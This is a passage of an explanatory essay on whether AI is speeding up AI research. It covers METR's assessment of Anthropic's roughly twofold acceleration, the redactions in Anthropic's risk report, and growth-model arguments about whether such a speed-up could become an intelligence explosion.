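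In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it made a borderline result sound clear.

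By November the estimates were higher. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes a filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market launch as saying that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. A few days later, METR's main assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

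METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If so, progress from better methods and data must have sped up by more than total progress did. By Ho and colleagues' figures, compute had contributed slightly less than half of past progress. If compute's contribution continued at the same rate, the rest would have to become about 2.7 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's split may differ, so this is only an illustration.

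#### How strong is this evidence?

METR had unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

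The index also measures work that is easy to check, and METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's heavy redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. That may be true, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the main question.

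Some sceptics reply that Anthropic's progress comes from its rapidly growing spending on compute. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this objection, because companies also use compute to run experiments and research agents. OpenAI's use of agents has grown quickly. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

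Staff surveys don't fill the gap. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey in May, including that the sample was too small. If research had become 12 times as fast, the index should have shown far more than a doubling.

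#### A speed-up is not yet an explosion

Even if METR is right about the doubling, that doesn't show λ is greater than β. Suppose both are 0.5, research effort has been growing steadily, and AI then makes everyone four times as productive in a one-time jump. The growth rate of A doubles at first, because the square root of 4 is 2. But as A rises above its old trend, the remaining ideas are harder, and growth slows back toward its old rate as A approaches four times that trend. For growth to keep accelerating, each new model has to increase research effort by enough to outpace the rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues also require this to happen with outside inputs held fixed, but Anthropic has been greatly increasing its spending.

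METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists people and doesn't yet do most research alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

Naam argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's November findings are evidence against this at Anthropic, though not necessarily in the rest of the industry. His other arguments are stronger. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists them. They include the claims that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that progress requires exponentially more money and compute. The same article describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas,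 who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, that makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems to improve at AI research extremely quickly, as they have at mathematics. He thinks both fields offer many easy gains to an extremely persistent system. This is plausible for programming and small experiments, but less convincing for large models. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply, while testing a new training method at full scale may take months and a great deal of money.

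### Would intelligence grow as fast as efficiency?

An explosion in algorithmic efficiency could leave AI systems much better at some things than at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at optimising programs while making slow progress on work that is hard to check. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system can't become good at solving problems without access to them, and that the real world supplies them slowly. On that view, AI would have to spend time in ordinary jobs, and faster research in a data centre couldn't replace that experience. But narrow progress might also lead to a method for learning from much less experience, which would make the shortage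 of problems matter less.

How much a higher A raises intelligence depends on how the two are related. With λ = 0.6, A grows about a trillionfold in 14 years. If intelligence is proportional to A, it also grows a trillionfold. If it rises with the base-2 logarithm of A, it gains 40 points, as much as it would in 40 years of ordinary exponential growth in A. Progress accelerates in both cases, since each point takes 93 per cent as long as the one before. If λ equals β, however, intelligence grows exponentially in the proportional case and linearly in the logarithmic one.

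The choice can also affect the loop. The standard model assumes that doubling A doubles research effort, which is reasonable if a more efficient method lets a company run twice as many copies of the same researcher. But if copies add little and research effort depends on how intelligent each system is, effort may rise only with the logarithm of A. The growth rate is then k × (log A)^λ × A^(−β), which eventually falls for any positive β, however large λ is. Tadepalli's doubt that any number of first-year students could match one outstanding researcher is therefore also a reason to doubt the explosion.
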